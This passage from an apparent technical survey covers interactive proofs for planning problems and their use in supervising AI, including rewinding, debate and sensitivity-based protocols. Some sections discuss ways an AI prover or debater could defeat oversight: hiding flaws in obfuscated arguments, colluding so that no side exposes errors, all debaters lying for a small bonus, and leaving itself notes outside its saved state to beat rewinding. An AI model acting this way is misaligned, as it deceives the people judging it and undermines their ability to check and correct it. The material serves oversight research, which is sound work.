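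Bovy and colleagues prove the PSPACE-hardness in the second row with an environment that shows the player the state with probability 1/2 at each step. The player may never see the state, so finding a strategy that never fails still requires solving the original hidden-state problem. Over 100 steps, the chance of never seeing it is 2^(−100). An approximate planner can ignore this chance, and because such an environment is 1/2-decodable, approximate planning takes only quasipolynomial time.

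The third row has short certificates because the player's knowledge depends only on the last state seen, when it appeared and the actions since then. A strategy can therefore be a table with one action for each combination of last state, time of last sighting and current time. For 1,000 states and 100 steps, this table has about 5 million entries. But the designer must know how reliable the sensor is. Bovy and colleagues show that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the probability of seeing the state is uncertain and the strategy has to work in the worst case.

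Revelations can also help prove that no strategy wins with probability 1 in a POMDP that lacks them. Belly and colleagues add a small chance of revealing the state to every transition of an arbitrary POMDP. The player can ignore the extra signals, so if no strategy wins with probability 1 in the new model, none does in the original. Suppose the tiger player must open a door after exactly one listen. Full visibility would let the player always win, so an upper bound based on it cannot rule out a winning strategy in the original problem. If the player instead has a 5% chance of receiving an unmistakable signal, no strategy wins with probability 1, so none does in the original problem either.

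## Interactive proofs with one prover

Most of the restrictions that make hidden-state planning decidable do not provide short certificates, even when play ends after a fixed number of steps. A verifier can instead check claims about these planning problems through an interactive proof, in which it questions an untrusted prover.

### Arthur and Merlin

Babai introduced one kind of interactive proof in 1985 as a game between King Arthur and his wizard, Merlin. Babai and Moran (1988) describe Merlin as having unlimited computing power and wanting to convince Arthur of a claim. Arthur has only polynomial time and does not trust Merlin. They take turns writing down strings. Arthur's strings are random, and Merlin chooses his after seeing everything written so far. A polynomial-time referee then decides whether Merlin has won. If Merlin plays optimally, his chance of winning must be above 2/3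 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false.

This is a game against nature, with Merlin as the player and Arthur as the source of coin flips, except for the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. In Papadimitriou's games, the player's best chance may be so close to 1/2 that Arthur could not tell from watching Merlin play whether it is above 1/2. With the gap, Arthur can play 100 games and accept the claim if Merlin wins at least half of them. If the claim is false, Arthur accepts it with probability below 0.4%.

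Babai and Moran's favourite example of a randomised proof is a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Merlin claims that two networks differ in more than the labels on their points. Arthur secretly picks one of the two by flipping a coin, relabels its points at random and asks Merlin which one it was. Merlin can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the relabelled copy contains no clue and he is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with probability about one in a million. Arthur's coin flips are secret here, but Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any such protocol can be turned into one with public flips.

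An interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone can check a certificate years later, but the record of an exchange proves nothing to an outsider, because Arthur and Merlin could have invented it together. Babai and Moran suggest that a committee could toss the coins, as long as at least one member is trustworthy.

They also proved that any claim provable in a longer game with a fixed number of moves can be proved in two moves, a question and a reply. They thought it plausible that some coNP claims could not be proved even with polynomially many moves, but in 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a protocol for counting problems, which covers all of coNP, and Shamir extended it to PSPACE. Requiring a gap therefore does not reduce the power of games with polynomially many moves, since every game against nature can be rewritten as a game with a gap.

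### The sum-check protocol

The protocol for counting problems is called sum-check. Suppose a strategy succeeds if at least one of two coin flips, r₁ and r₂, comes up 1. The prover claims that three of the four possible sequences lead to success, so the probability of success is 3/4.

The first step is to turn the condition for success into a polynomial. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The success polynomial is therefore r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂, which equals 1 for the sequences that succeed and 0 for the one that fails. The claim is that its four values add up to 3. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

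1. The prover adds up the polynomial over both values of r₂ and leaves r₁ as an unknown X. This gives X for r₂ = 0 and 1 for r₂ = 1, so the prover sends X + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say X = 5. The claim is now that the sum over r₂ is 6 when r₁ = 5.
3. The prover sets r₁ to 5, leaves r₂ as an unknown Y and sends 5 + Y − 5Y = 5 − 4Y.
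4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6, and picks another random number, say Y = 7. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.
5. The verifier evaluates the success polynomial once, at r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 7. The result is 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the values match and the verifier accepts.

The numbers 5 and 7 do not represent outcomes of a coin flip, but they are useful because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. An incorrect polynomial therefore gives the wrong value at almost every point. The table compares the honest prover with one who claims that the strategy always succeeds.

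| Step | Claimed total 3 | Claimed total 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Its value at X = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4Y | 5 + Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Its value at Y = 7 | 78 | 12 |
| The verifier's own evaluation | 78 | 78 |

The dishonest prover passes every check except the last, which it can pass only by luck. Its first polynomial has to differ from X + 1, because X + 1 gives a total of 3, not the claimed total. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and the verifier picks that point with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim, and the second polynomial gives it one more chance of at most 1/101. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

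A larger modulus makes this probability negligible. For n coin flips, a polynomial of degree at most d in each flip, and a prime modulus p, the probability is at most nd/p. For 50 flips, degree 10 and p = 2^61 − 1, this is about 2 in 10^16. The modulus must also be larger than the largest possible total, which is 2^50 here. The verifier reads 50 polynomials with at most 11 coefficients each and evaluates the formula once, instead of going through 2^50 sequences of flips.

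Sum-check can therefore verify the exact value of a strategy in a succinct model, a PP-complete problem that probably has no short certificates. It can distinguish a success probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + 2^(−50), while simulation would need more than 10^30 runs to do so. If the strategy is a program, the formula needs extra variables for the intermediate results. The coin flips determine the values of these variables, so adding them doesn't change the total.

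### Claims about the best strategy

Sum-check handles coin flips, but a claim about the best strategy also involves the player's choices. In the formula game against a clever opponent, the player wins if there is a value for the first variable such that, for all values of the second, there is a value for the third, and so on, that makes the formula true. Since "there is" works like "or" and "for all" works like "and", the same rules turn the whole statement into arithmetic. But each "there is" or "for all" can double the degree of the polynomial. After 50 of them, the prover's polynomials could have degree 2^50, which would make them far too long for the verifier to read.

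The solution uses the fact that 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Replacing x³y + 3x² with xy + 3x changes nothing when x is 0 or 1, so Couillard and colleagues reduce every exponent to 1 after each step. The prover must justify each reduction in an extra round, in which the verifier compares the two polynomials at 0 and 1 and then picks a new random number. A formula with 50 variables takes about 1,300 rounds.

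Such a formula can express any computation that uses polynomial memory, even one that takes 2^200 steps. The formula states that there is a memory state at the halfway point such that, for each half of the computation, the program gets from the start of that half to its end. Repeating the halving 200 times leaves single steps, which are easy to check.

Planning with hidden states over a fixed number of steps needs only polynomial memory, so it has interactive proofs. The formula encodes that the planning algorithm outputs "yes" if the prover claims that some strategy earns at least 5, and "no" if the prover claims that none does. The verifier can check either claim in polynomial time, although neither kind of claim has short certificates in general unless NP equals PSPACE.

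The proof establishes what the best strategy achieves without writing it out, which may be impossible. A player who wants to follow the strategy can ask the prover at each step for an action and a proof that no other action is better. The claim that no other action is better is also about planning over a fixed number of steps.

With one prover, a polynomial-time verifier can decide only problems in PSPACE. The prover is in effect a player whose partly hidden environment is the verifier, so an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the prover's best chance of being accepted.

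### The work of the honest prover

These protocols save the verifier's time but not the prover's. With 50 coin flips, the honest prover must add 2^49 terms to produce the first sum-check polynomial. For the full PSPACE protocol, Couillard and colleagues note that the standard prover builds a complete truth table and needs exponential time even when the formula is easy to solve. In the worst case, no prover can be much faster. If an honest prover could always work in polynomial time, a computer could run both the prover and the verifier and solve every PSPACE problem efficiently.

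The prover does not need this much computation on easy cases. Couillard and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that can store large logical formulas compactly. Their prover took only a constant factor longer to prove an answer than to find it. Any practical checker of this type, such as the interactive model checker iSMC, needs a prover that avoids full enumeration.

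Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum instead restricted the computations. In their doubly-efficient protocol, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work. The theorem, as restated in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), covers computations by a circuit of logic gates with a regular layout. Let S be the number of gates and D the depth, the length of the longest chain in which each gate takes the previous gate's output as input. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is proportional to the length of the input plus D, apart from factors polynomial in log S.

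The protocol works backwards from the output, one layer of gates at a time. It represents the values in each layer by a polynomial, written as a sum over the values in the layer below. Sum-check reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the polynomial for the layer below at a single point. The last claim is about the input, and the verifier can check it directly.

Suppose a page of rules describes a building with 2^30 states, and a robot follows a simple memoryless strategy for 100 steps. Computing the exact probability of success takes about 10^11 updates, one per state and step. The updates within a step do not depend on one another, so the depth of the computation is only a few thousand. The prover needs a large computer, while the verifier's work grows with the depth and the length of the rules.

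The advantage is smaller in other cases. For a model whose states are listed explicitly, the prover can send the solution of the linear equations, and the verifier can check it by substituting it into them. Finding an optimal strategy for an MDP is P-complete, and theorists do not expect P-complete problems to have shallow circuits. If a circuit's depth is close to its number of gates, the verifier saves almost no work.

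For MDPs, the prover can use a table of upper bounds instead. The verifier does not have to read the table, even if it has a billion entries. In a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, the prover first sends a short hash that fixes the whole table, and then proves that the fixed table satisfies all the Bellman inequalities. A prover who found two tables with the same hash could cheat, so the proof holds only against provers with too little computing power to find them. Cryptographers call such a proof an argument.

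### Environments that are black boxes

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluated the success polynomial at 5 and 7. This was possible because the verifier had the formula. Suppose instead that the only way to find out whether the strategy succeeds is to run a simulator with hidden code or to ask a human judge. Such a source can answer for coin flips of 0 and 1, but not for 5 and 7. The verifier could still calculate the missing value by weighting the answers for all four sequences:

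0 · 24 + 1 · (−28) + 1 · (−30) + 1 · 35 = −23.

With 50 flips, this would take 2^50 answers, and the protocol would save nothing.

Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind an oracle, and say that a proof relativizes if it still works when every party can consult an arbitrary oracle. The proof that IP equals PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with one-prover interactive proofs, does not relativize. This explains why Babai and Moran guessed wrong. They cited an oracle, built by Fortnow and Sipser, relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs, but that result does not apply to problems with an explicit description.

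No protocol can avoid this problem for every oracle. Suppose the prover claims that a strategy succeeds on all 2^50 sequences, but it actually fails on one, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can answer exactly as an honest one would if there were no failure. A verifier who tests 1,000 sequences has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the failure. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports a stronger result by Bouland and colleagues, who constructed an oracle for which one prover cannot even verify everything that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time. Without an oracle, one prover can, because all those problems are in PSPACE.

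Chen and colleagues want to use interactive proofs to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for people to check in full. In one of their examples, a language model writes a long legal contract, and only a person can judge whether each passage is correct. They quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Debate between two provers relativizes, but it relies on one of them being truthful. Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the computation or the oracle instead.

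### Spot checks for robust computations

The main condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false output, a prover must therefore falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, so a random sample of them will probably contain a false one.

Suppose a program simulates 1,000 runs of a strategy, asks a human judge whether each one succeeded, and outputs "yes" if more than half did. If the judge would approve 380 runs, a dishonest prover has to falsify at least 121 judgements to get a "yes". In the simplest protocol, the prover records all the questions and answers, sends a hash of the record, and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then opens random entries and asks the judge those questions. With 60 checks, the verifier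 misses every false entry with probability below 0.05%.

The guarantee depends on the computation being robust, and the verifier may not know whether it is. If the judge would approve 490 runs, the prover has to falsify only 11 judgements, and 60 checks miss all 11 about half the time.

Robustness falls if the environment is also a black box. With 100 responses per run, one false response may turn a failure into a success, so 121 false entries among 100,000 could change the output. The verifier then needs thousands of checks for the same confidence. Some important claims are not robust at all, because a single answer can refute them. Examples are the claims that no run ends in disaster and that no plan reaches the goal.

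Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on one answer means little. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless errors but not with errors that everyone makes. The protocol proves only that the output follows from the judge's answers, not that those answers are right. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

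They also give a protocol that needs no hash function and holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, as they do whenever a strategy reacts to what it observes, so a dishonest prover could adjust the record to suit the verifier's checks. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to begin by sending a checksum for each level of questions, where a question's level is one higher than that of the questions it depends on. At most one record close to the correct one matches each checksum.

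Their other condition is that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. The computation then need not be robust, and one question is enough. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the verifier compares them at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy has to provide its values at the new points. A human judge cannot do this, because a point such as (5, 7) does not correspond to a question a person could answer.

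### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by using the fact that the verifier often controls the computer on which an AI prover runs, and so can save the model's state and restore it later. The prover computes a long record of the computation but does not send it. To read an entry, the verifier restores the prover to the moment just after it fixed the record and asks for that entry. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them, and the verifier can treat the record as if it had been written down.

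In the table, n is the input length, ℓ is the number of oracle queries the computation makes, D is the depth of the computation, and d is the number of levels. The output is a single bit. The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors, and factors for the query length and the desired confidence.

| Protocol | Condition | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Holds against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
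| Checksums | ε-robust | d/ε | d · (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Hash of the record | ε-robust | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | n | Polynomial-time provers |
| Rewinding | ε-robust | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading the circuit once | Any prover that the verifier can fully rewind |

The rewinding protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI systems are putting such assumptions under scrutiny. They cite the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a preprint that, assuming those results are correct, gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much deployed cryptography relies on that problem being hard. The honest prover also runs in time linear in the size of the computation if ε is not too small.

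They tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and predicts whether they come from a given digit. The computation ran the classifier on up to 2^26 (about 67 million) random sets of pixels and took a majority vote. The verifier needed to query the classifier only about 76 times, because around 31% of the answers would have to be false to change the result, and 76 random checks would almost certainly find a false one. At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds for computing the vote directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

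The number of questions is the more informative result, because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table and a real judge would be far slower. But Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the vote was robust, and acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random samples without a prover. The protocol is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation processes the answers further, and the experiment tested neither case.

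A second experiment used rewinding instead of cryptographic commitments in an existing proof system for a hash function. This made the prover about twice as fast. Neither experiment includes the overhead of saving and restoring a large model's state, which the protocol does before every question about the record.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file or send a message over a network could leave itself a note about the verifier's earlier questions, so the verifier has to restore those systems too or cut the prover off from them.

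## Debate and proofs with several provers

A polynomial-time verifier that questions one prover can check only claims in PSPACE. This class includes planning with hidden states over a fixed number of steps, but not Dec-POMDPs or succinct models without a step limit, unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. A second prover can extend the range by an amount that depends on whether the two provers are opponents or partners and on what each knows about the other's messages.

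### Opponents who debate in public

In a public debate, one prover (Alice) defends a claim and another (Bob) attacks it. Each sees everything the other writes. A polynomial-time referee then reads the transcript and names the winner. As Feigenbaum explains, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that such debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The repeated halving that turns a long computation into a short formula also works as a debate. Alice writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left for the referee to check. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false, so Bob can pick a false half in every round.

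This debate needs no polynomials, so it still works if some steps consult a black box such as a human judge. But Bob has to know which half is false, and finding out may take as much work as running the whole computation.

### Opponents with private messages

The referee can instead talk to each prover separately. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that this lets the referee verify problems in EXPTIME if the exchange has polynomially many rounds, but only those in PSPACE if it has one round. An exponential-time computation can fill an exponentially large memory, so Alice could not write out the memory's contents halfway through the computation. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that Feige and Kilian instead describe the computation with polynomials, using the technique behind sum-check.

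Debates between competing provers can decide only problems in EXPTIME. A prover whose answers are predictable may lose, as in the game of heads and tails, so each prover needs a random strategy. A complete plan is exponentially long, and listing a probability for every plan would take doubly exponentially many numbers. But a prover who remembers everything can randomise separately at each point, which takes only exponentially many. Koller and Megiddo's linear programming method then finds the best strategies in exponential time. Gutoski and Watrous (2008) proved in *Toward a General Theory of Quantum Games* that the same limit holds when the provers exchange quantum messages with the referee.

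A referee with two such opponents can therefore check claims about succinct MDPs without a step limit and claims about winning with probability 1 when the state is hidden. The referee can check both "yes" and "no" claims because EXPTIME contains the complement of each of its problems.

### Provers who forget and provers kept apart

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor studied how the claims a referee can check depend on the provers' information and memory in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995). Provers have perfect information in a public debate and imperfect information when their messages are private. They still have perfect recall if they remember all their own messages. If Alice has imperfect recall and forgets earlier questions, the referee can check exactly the claims in NEXP.

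If Alice forgets earlier questions, she cannot adapt her answers to them, which helps the referee. In the simplest case, her strategy is a table with one fixed answer per question. The table can be exponentially long, but the referee can test its consistency without having it written out. The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues uses the same effect by restoring an AI prover to a saved state, which makes it forget what came after.

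Two provers are just as useful if the referee keeps them apart, because neither knows what the other was asked. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the claim that a network's points can be split into two groups so that at least 90% of the links run between the groups. The referee picks a random link and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen independently. Each prover replies with a group, 0 or 1. The replies must match if the provers received the same point and differ if they received different points.

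If the claim is true, provers who have agreed on a good split pass with probability at least 95%. If no split separates more than 60% of the links, they pass with probability at most 90%, and repeating the test widens the gap. For example, if the network is three points all linked to one another, a split can separate only two of the three links, so the provers pass with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. A single prover who saw both questions would always pass.

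For a network of 2^50 points described by a few rules, the questions are only 50 bits long and the replies are single bits. But a false claim might break the rules at only one point, and random questions would almost never find that point. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the problems verifiable with separated provers are exactly those in NEXP. To catch such errors, they made the provers encode their table as a polynomial, so that a single change shows up at almost every point, as in sum-check. A multilinearity test checks that the replies come from such a polynomial. According to *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), two provers and one round of questions are enough.

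Separated provers are in the same position as the agents in a Dec-POMDP. Questions correspond to signals, replies to actions, and the referee's acceptance to the shared reward. The provers can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, but then each must act on its own signals. Bernstein and colleagues themselves noted this connection to the work of Babai and colleagues. The tiling environment in Bernstein and colleagues' hardness proof is a kind of referee, but it may catch a mistake with only a tiny probability. That is enough to prove hardness, but the referee in a proof system needs a much better chance of catching a false claim.

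Two separated provers can thus show that some joint strategy in a Dec-POMDP reaches a threshold within a fixed number of steps. The opposite claim, that no joint strategy does, belongs to coNEXP, the class of NEXP problems with yes and no answers swapped. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that the referee can check such claims if Bob is the one who forgets. If a good joint strategy existed, Bob could defend it under questioning, so his failure is evidence that none exists.

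### Entangled provers

Separated provers could also share entangled quantum particles. Measuring these can correlate their replies in ways that no prior agreement can, although it does not let them communicate. In the three-point network, entangled provers can always give matching replies about the same point and give different replies about different points three-quarters of the time. They therefore pass with probability 7/8, compared with 5/6 for provers without entanglement.

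Entanglement therefore helps dishonest provers, and for years it was unclear how much a referee could still verify. In *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, Ito and Vidick (2012) proved that a referee can still verify a "yes" answer to any problem in NEXP. Honest provers can also use entanglement, so the referee can set them harder tasks. Ji and colleagues showed how to turn any computer program into a test for two entangled provers. If the program halts, the provers can pass with probability as close to 1 as they like, and if it runs forever, they pass with probability at most 1/2. A referee can use this test to verify a "yes" answer to any semidecidable problem.

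Provers who share entangled particles can convince a verifier that some strategy for a POMDP without a step limit beats a threshold, even when the shortest good plan is far too long to read. The honest provers may need more entangled particles than any computable bound allows. If a computable bound were always enough, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by searching through the provers' strategies.

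| Provers | Claims the referee can check | Planning claims at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, or two opponents in public | PSPACE | The best value of a POMDP over a fixed number of steps |
| Two opponents with private messages and many rounds | EXPTIME | Values of succinct MDPs without a step limit; winning with probability 1 in a POMDP |
| Two separated partners, or one prover who forgets | NEXP | Some joint strategy for a Dec-POMDP reaches a threshold in a fixed number of steps |
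| Alice, and a Bob who forgets | coNEXP | No joint strategy for the Dec-POMDP reaches it |
| Two separated partners who share entanglement | Every semidecidable problem | Some strategy for a POMDP without a step limit beats a threshold |

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate the answer to a question while a person judges. The systems' rewards in training would depend on the verdict. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function's steps, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

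A judge may need to read very little to decide a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the input and transcript that the judge must inspect. In the basic protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and three values, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

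The same method shortens any public debate. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have done, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge then needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE. Conversely, a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ possible positions to read from in total. An answer that depends on all n bits of the input therefore requires reading at least about log n bits, and letting the judge make random choices barely helps. The judge in Condon and colleagues' debates needed only a constant number of bits because bits read from the input were not counted.

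These bounds assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob knows that Alice is wrong but cannot find the faulty gate, he loses.

### Arguments that hide their flaws

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with an argument that needs 1,000 subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false. If nobody can tell which one, Bob's best guess is right with probability 1/1,000. Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments. It can occur even if the debaters are equally able and both know the argument contains a flaw.

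Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the full argument down to steps that a person could judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for judgements that vary at random:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. Both debaters contribute to a random number that decides the bit, so neither can control it.
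3. Bob either lets the computation continue or challenges Alice's probability.
4. After a challenge, the judge samples that one step many times and rules against Alice if her probability was too far off. If Bob never makes a challenge, the last bit is the verdict.

Bob can check each step himself, so both honest debaters need only polynomial time. The protocol also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probability of each judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. Otherwise many small errors, each within the judge's tolerance, could add up to a wrong verdict. For example, if the final answer is "yes" only when 1,000 independent judgements are all "yes", lowering the probability of each "yes" judgement from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%.

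The number of samples does not depend on the length of the computation, but it grows with K², and the constants in the proof require tens of millions of samples even when K is 1. If each claim has 99 subclaims and the argument has three levels, Alice must also write out 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level. Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, Alice can send the judge other information by adjusting her probabilities within the tolerance.

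Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the subclaims but has Bob give a probability for each one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself, she also cannot tell which of Bob's probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce suitable probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses.

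This makes some correct arguments unusable. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. Each probability is almost right, but together they are compatible with exactly one subclaim always being false, which would make the main claim false too. Alice needs a stable argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the main claim. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original paper's definition of stability. Instability can cause a judge to reject a true claim, but it does not help a dishonest Alice defend a false one.

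### Sensitivity and the cost of a debate

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice after she has fixed her strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limitations. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose at most 49 do. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of her 66 are false, so Bob can pick one at random and find a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If she says that 50 do, a single false paper can change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1/50.

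Li and colleagues measure this difference by fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, weights of 1/17 give ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50, and with 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, it is 1,000. Alice loses at once if the ρ of her argument exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the process repeats for d levels until a person judges one small claim.

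If Alice's original answer is false, she is caught in each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels this is 1/64, so 191 debates are enough to catch her with probability 95%, and each debate uses one human judgement. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ^d. In this example, no such protocol could be 95% reliable with fewer than 58 judgements. They call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each question separately, not just to the hardest ones.

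| Protocol | What Alice's argument must satisfy | What an honest Bob must be able to do | When honesty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Short enough at each round for the judge | Find a false subclaim, however hard that is | On every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Fully written out and K-Lipschitz | Check every step | On every question, with high probability |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable | Estimate probabilities with effort similar to Alice's | On average, if Bob adapts to Alice |
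| Sensitivity-based debate | Sensitivity at most ρ at each level | Compute the weights and pick at random | On every question, after about ρ^d debates |

In the last protocol, Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false, so the debaters' abilities can be very unequal, and the judge's own computer could play Bob's part. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that a single prover can provide the same guarantees as a debate if the honest opponent is efficient. Bob matters most when he can find flaws that the judge's computer cannot, but that is also when obfuscated arguments are a danger.

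### Collusion, incentives and unreliable judges

If separated provers can communicate, they act as a single prover, and the guarantee for NEXP no longer holds. Debate protects against collusion by making one side's gain the other's loss. If both debaters benefit from a false verdict, Bob has no reason to point out Alice's errors.

False answers can win even when debaters do not conspire. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. A person then picks the answer most debaters chose, or the true answer if there is a tie, because the evidence slightly favours the truth. A debater's payoff depends mainly on whether the person picks its answer, and debaters who chose the same answer share the credit. Each debater also gets a slightly higher payoff if the person is wrong.

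With two debaters, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take all the credit. With three, there are no ties. The debaters end up giving the same answer and sharing the credit equally, so the small bonus for misleading the person leads all three to lie. If the bonus is instead for a correct answer and the evidence slightly favours the false one, debaters tell the truth in a group of three but lie in a group of two. Since the debaters always agree, they never present any evidence.

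Training the debaters is also difficult, because they have to learn what convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers a yes-or-no question with two possible arguments, one of which is decisive. If Alice uses the other, Bob's reply determines the verdict. Because Alice might always use the decisive argument, all of Bob's strategies have the same worst-case number of losses, even always agreeing with her. If he does always agree, and Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, which happens a quarter of the time, she wins every round and never learns the truth. Counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided fixes the problem in this example, and Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In another example, debaters with this improved objective can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while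 cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes. Suppose the best deterministic learners would make up to d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. With d = 10 and k = 20, that is about 200, ignoring constants. A learner shown the correct answers directly, except for 20 errors, could keep its mistakes to about 44 on a comparably hard problem.

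A safety argument that relies on debate training therefore needs more than a sound protocol. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists a trusted reward signal among the assumptions of one such argument, with others about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Whether judges supply that signal depends on what they can see. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently work better than having judges answer directly.

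## What implemented checkers have achieved

Programs that solve MDPs can return wrong answers. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four causes: bugs, algorithms that are not always correct, rounding errors, and faults in outside software such as linear-programming solvers. A program that only checks answers can be much simpler than a solver, and researchers have built some simple enough to prove correct.

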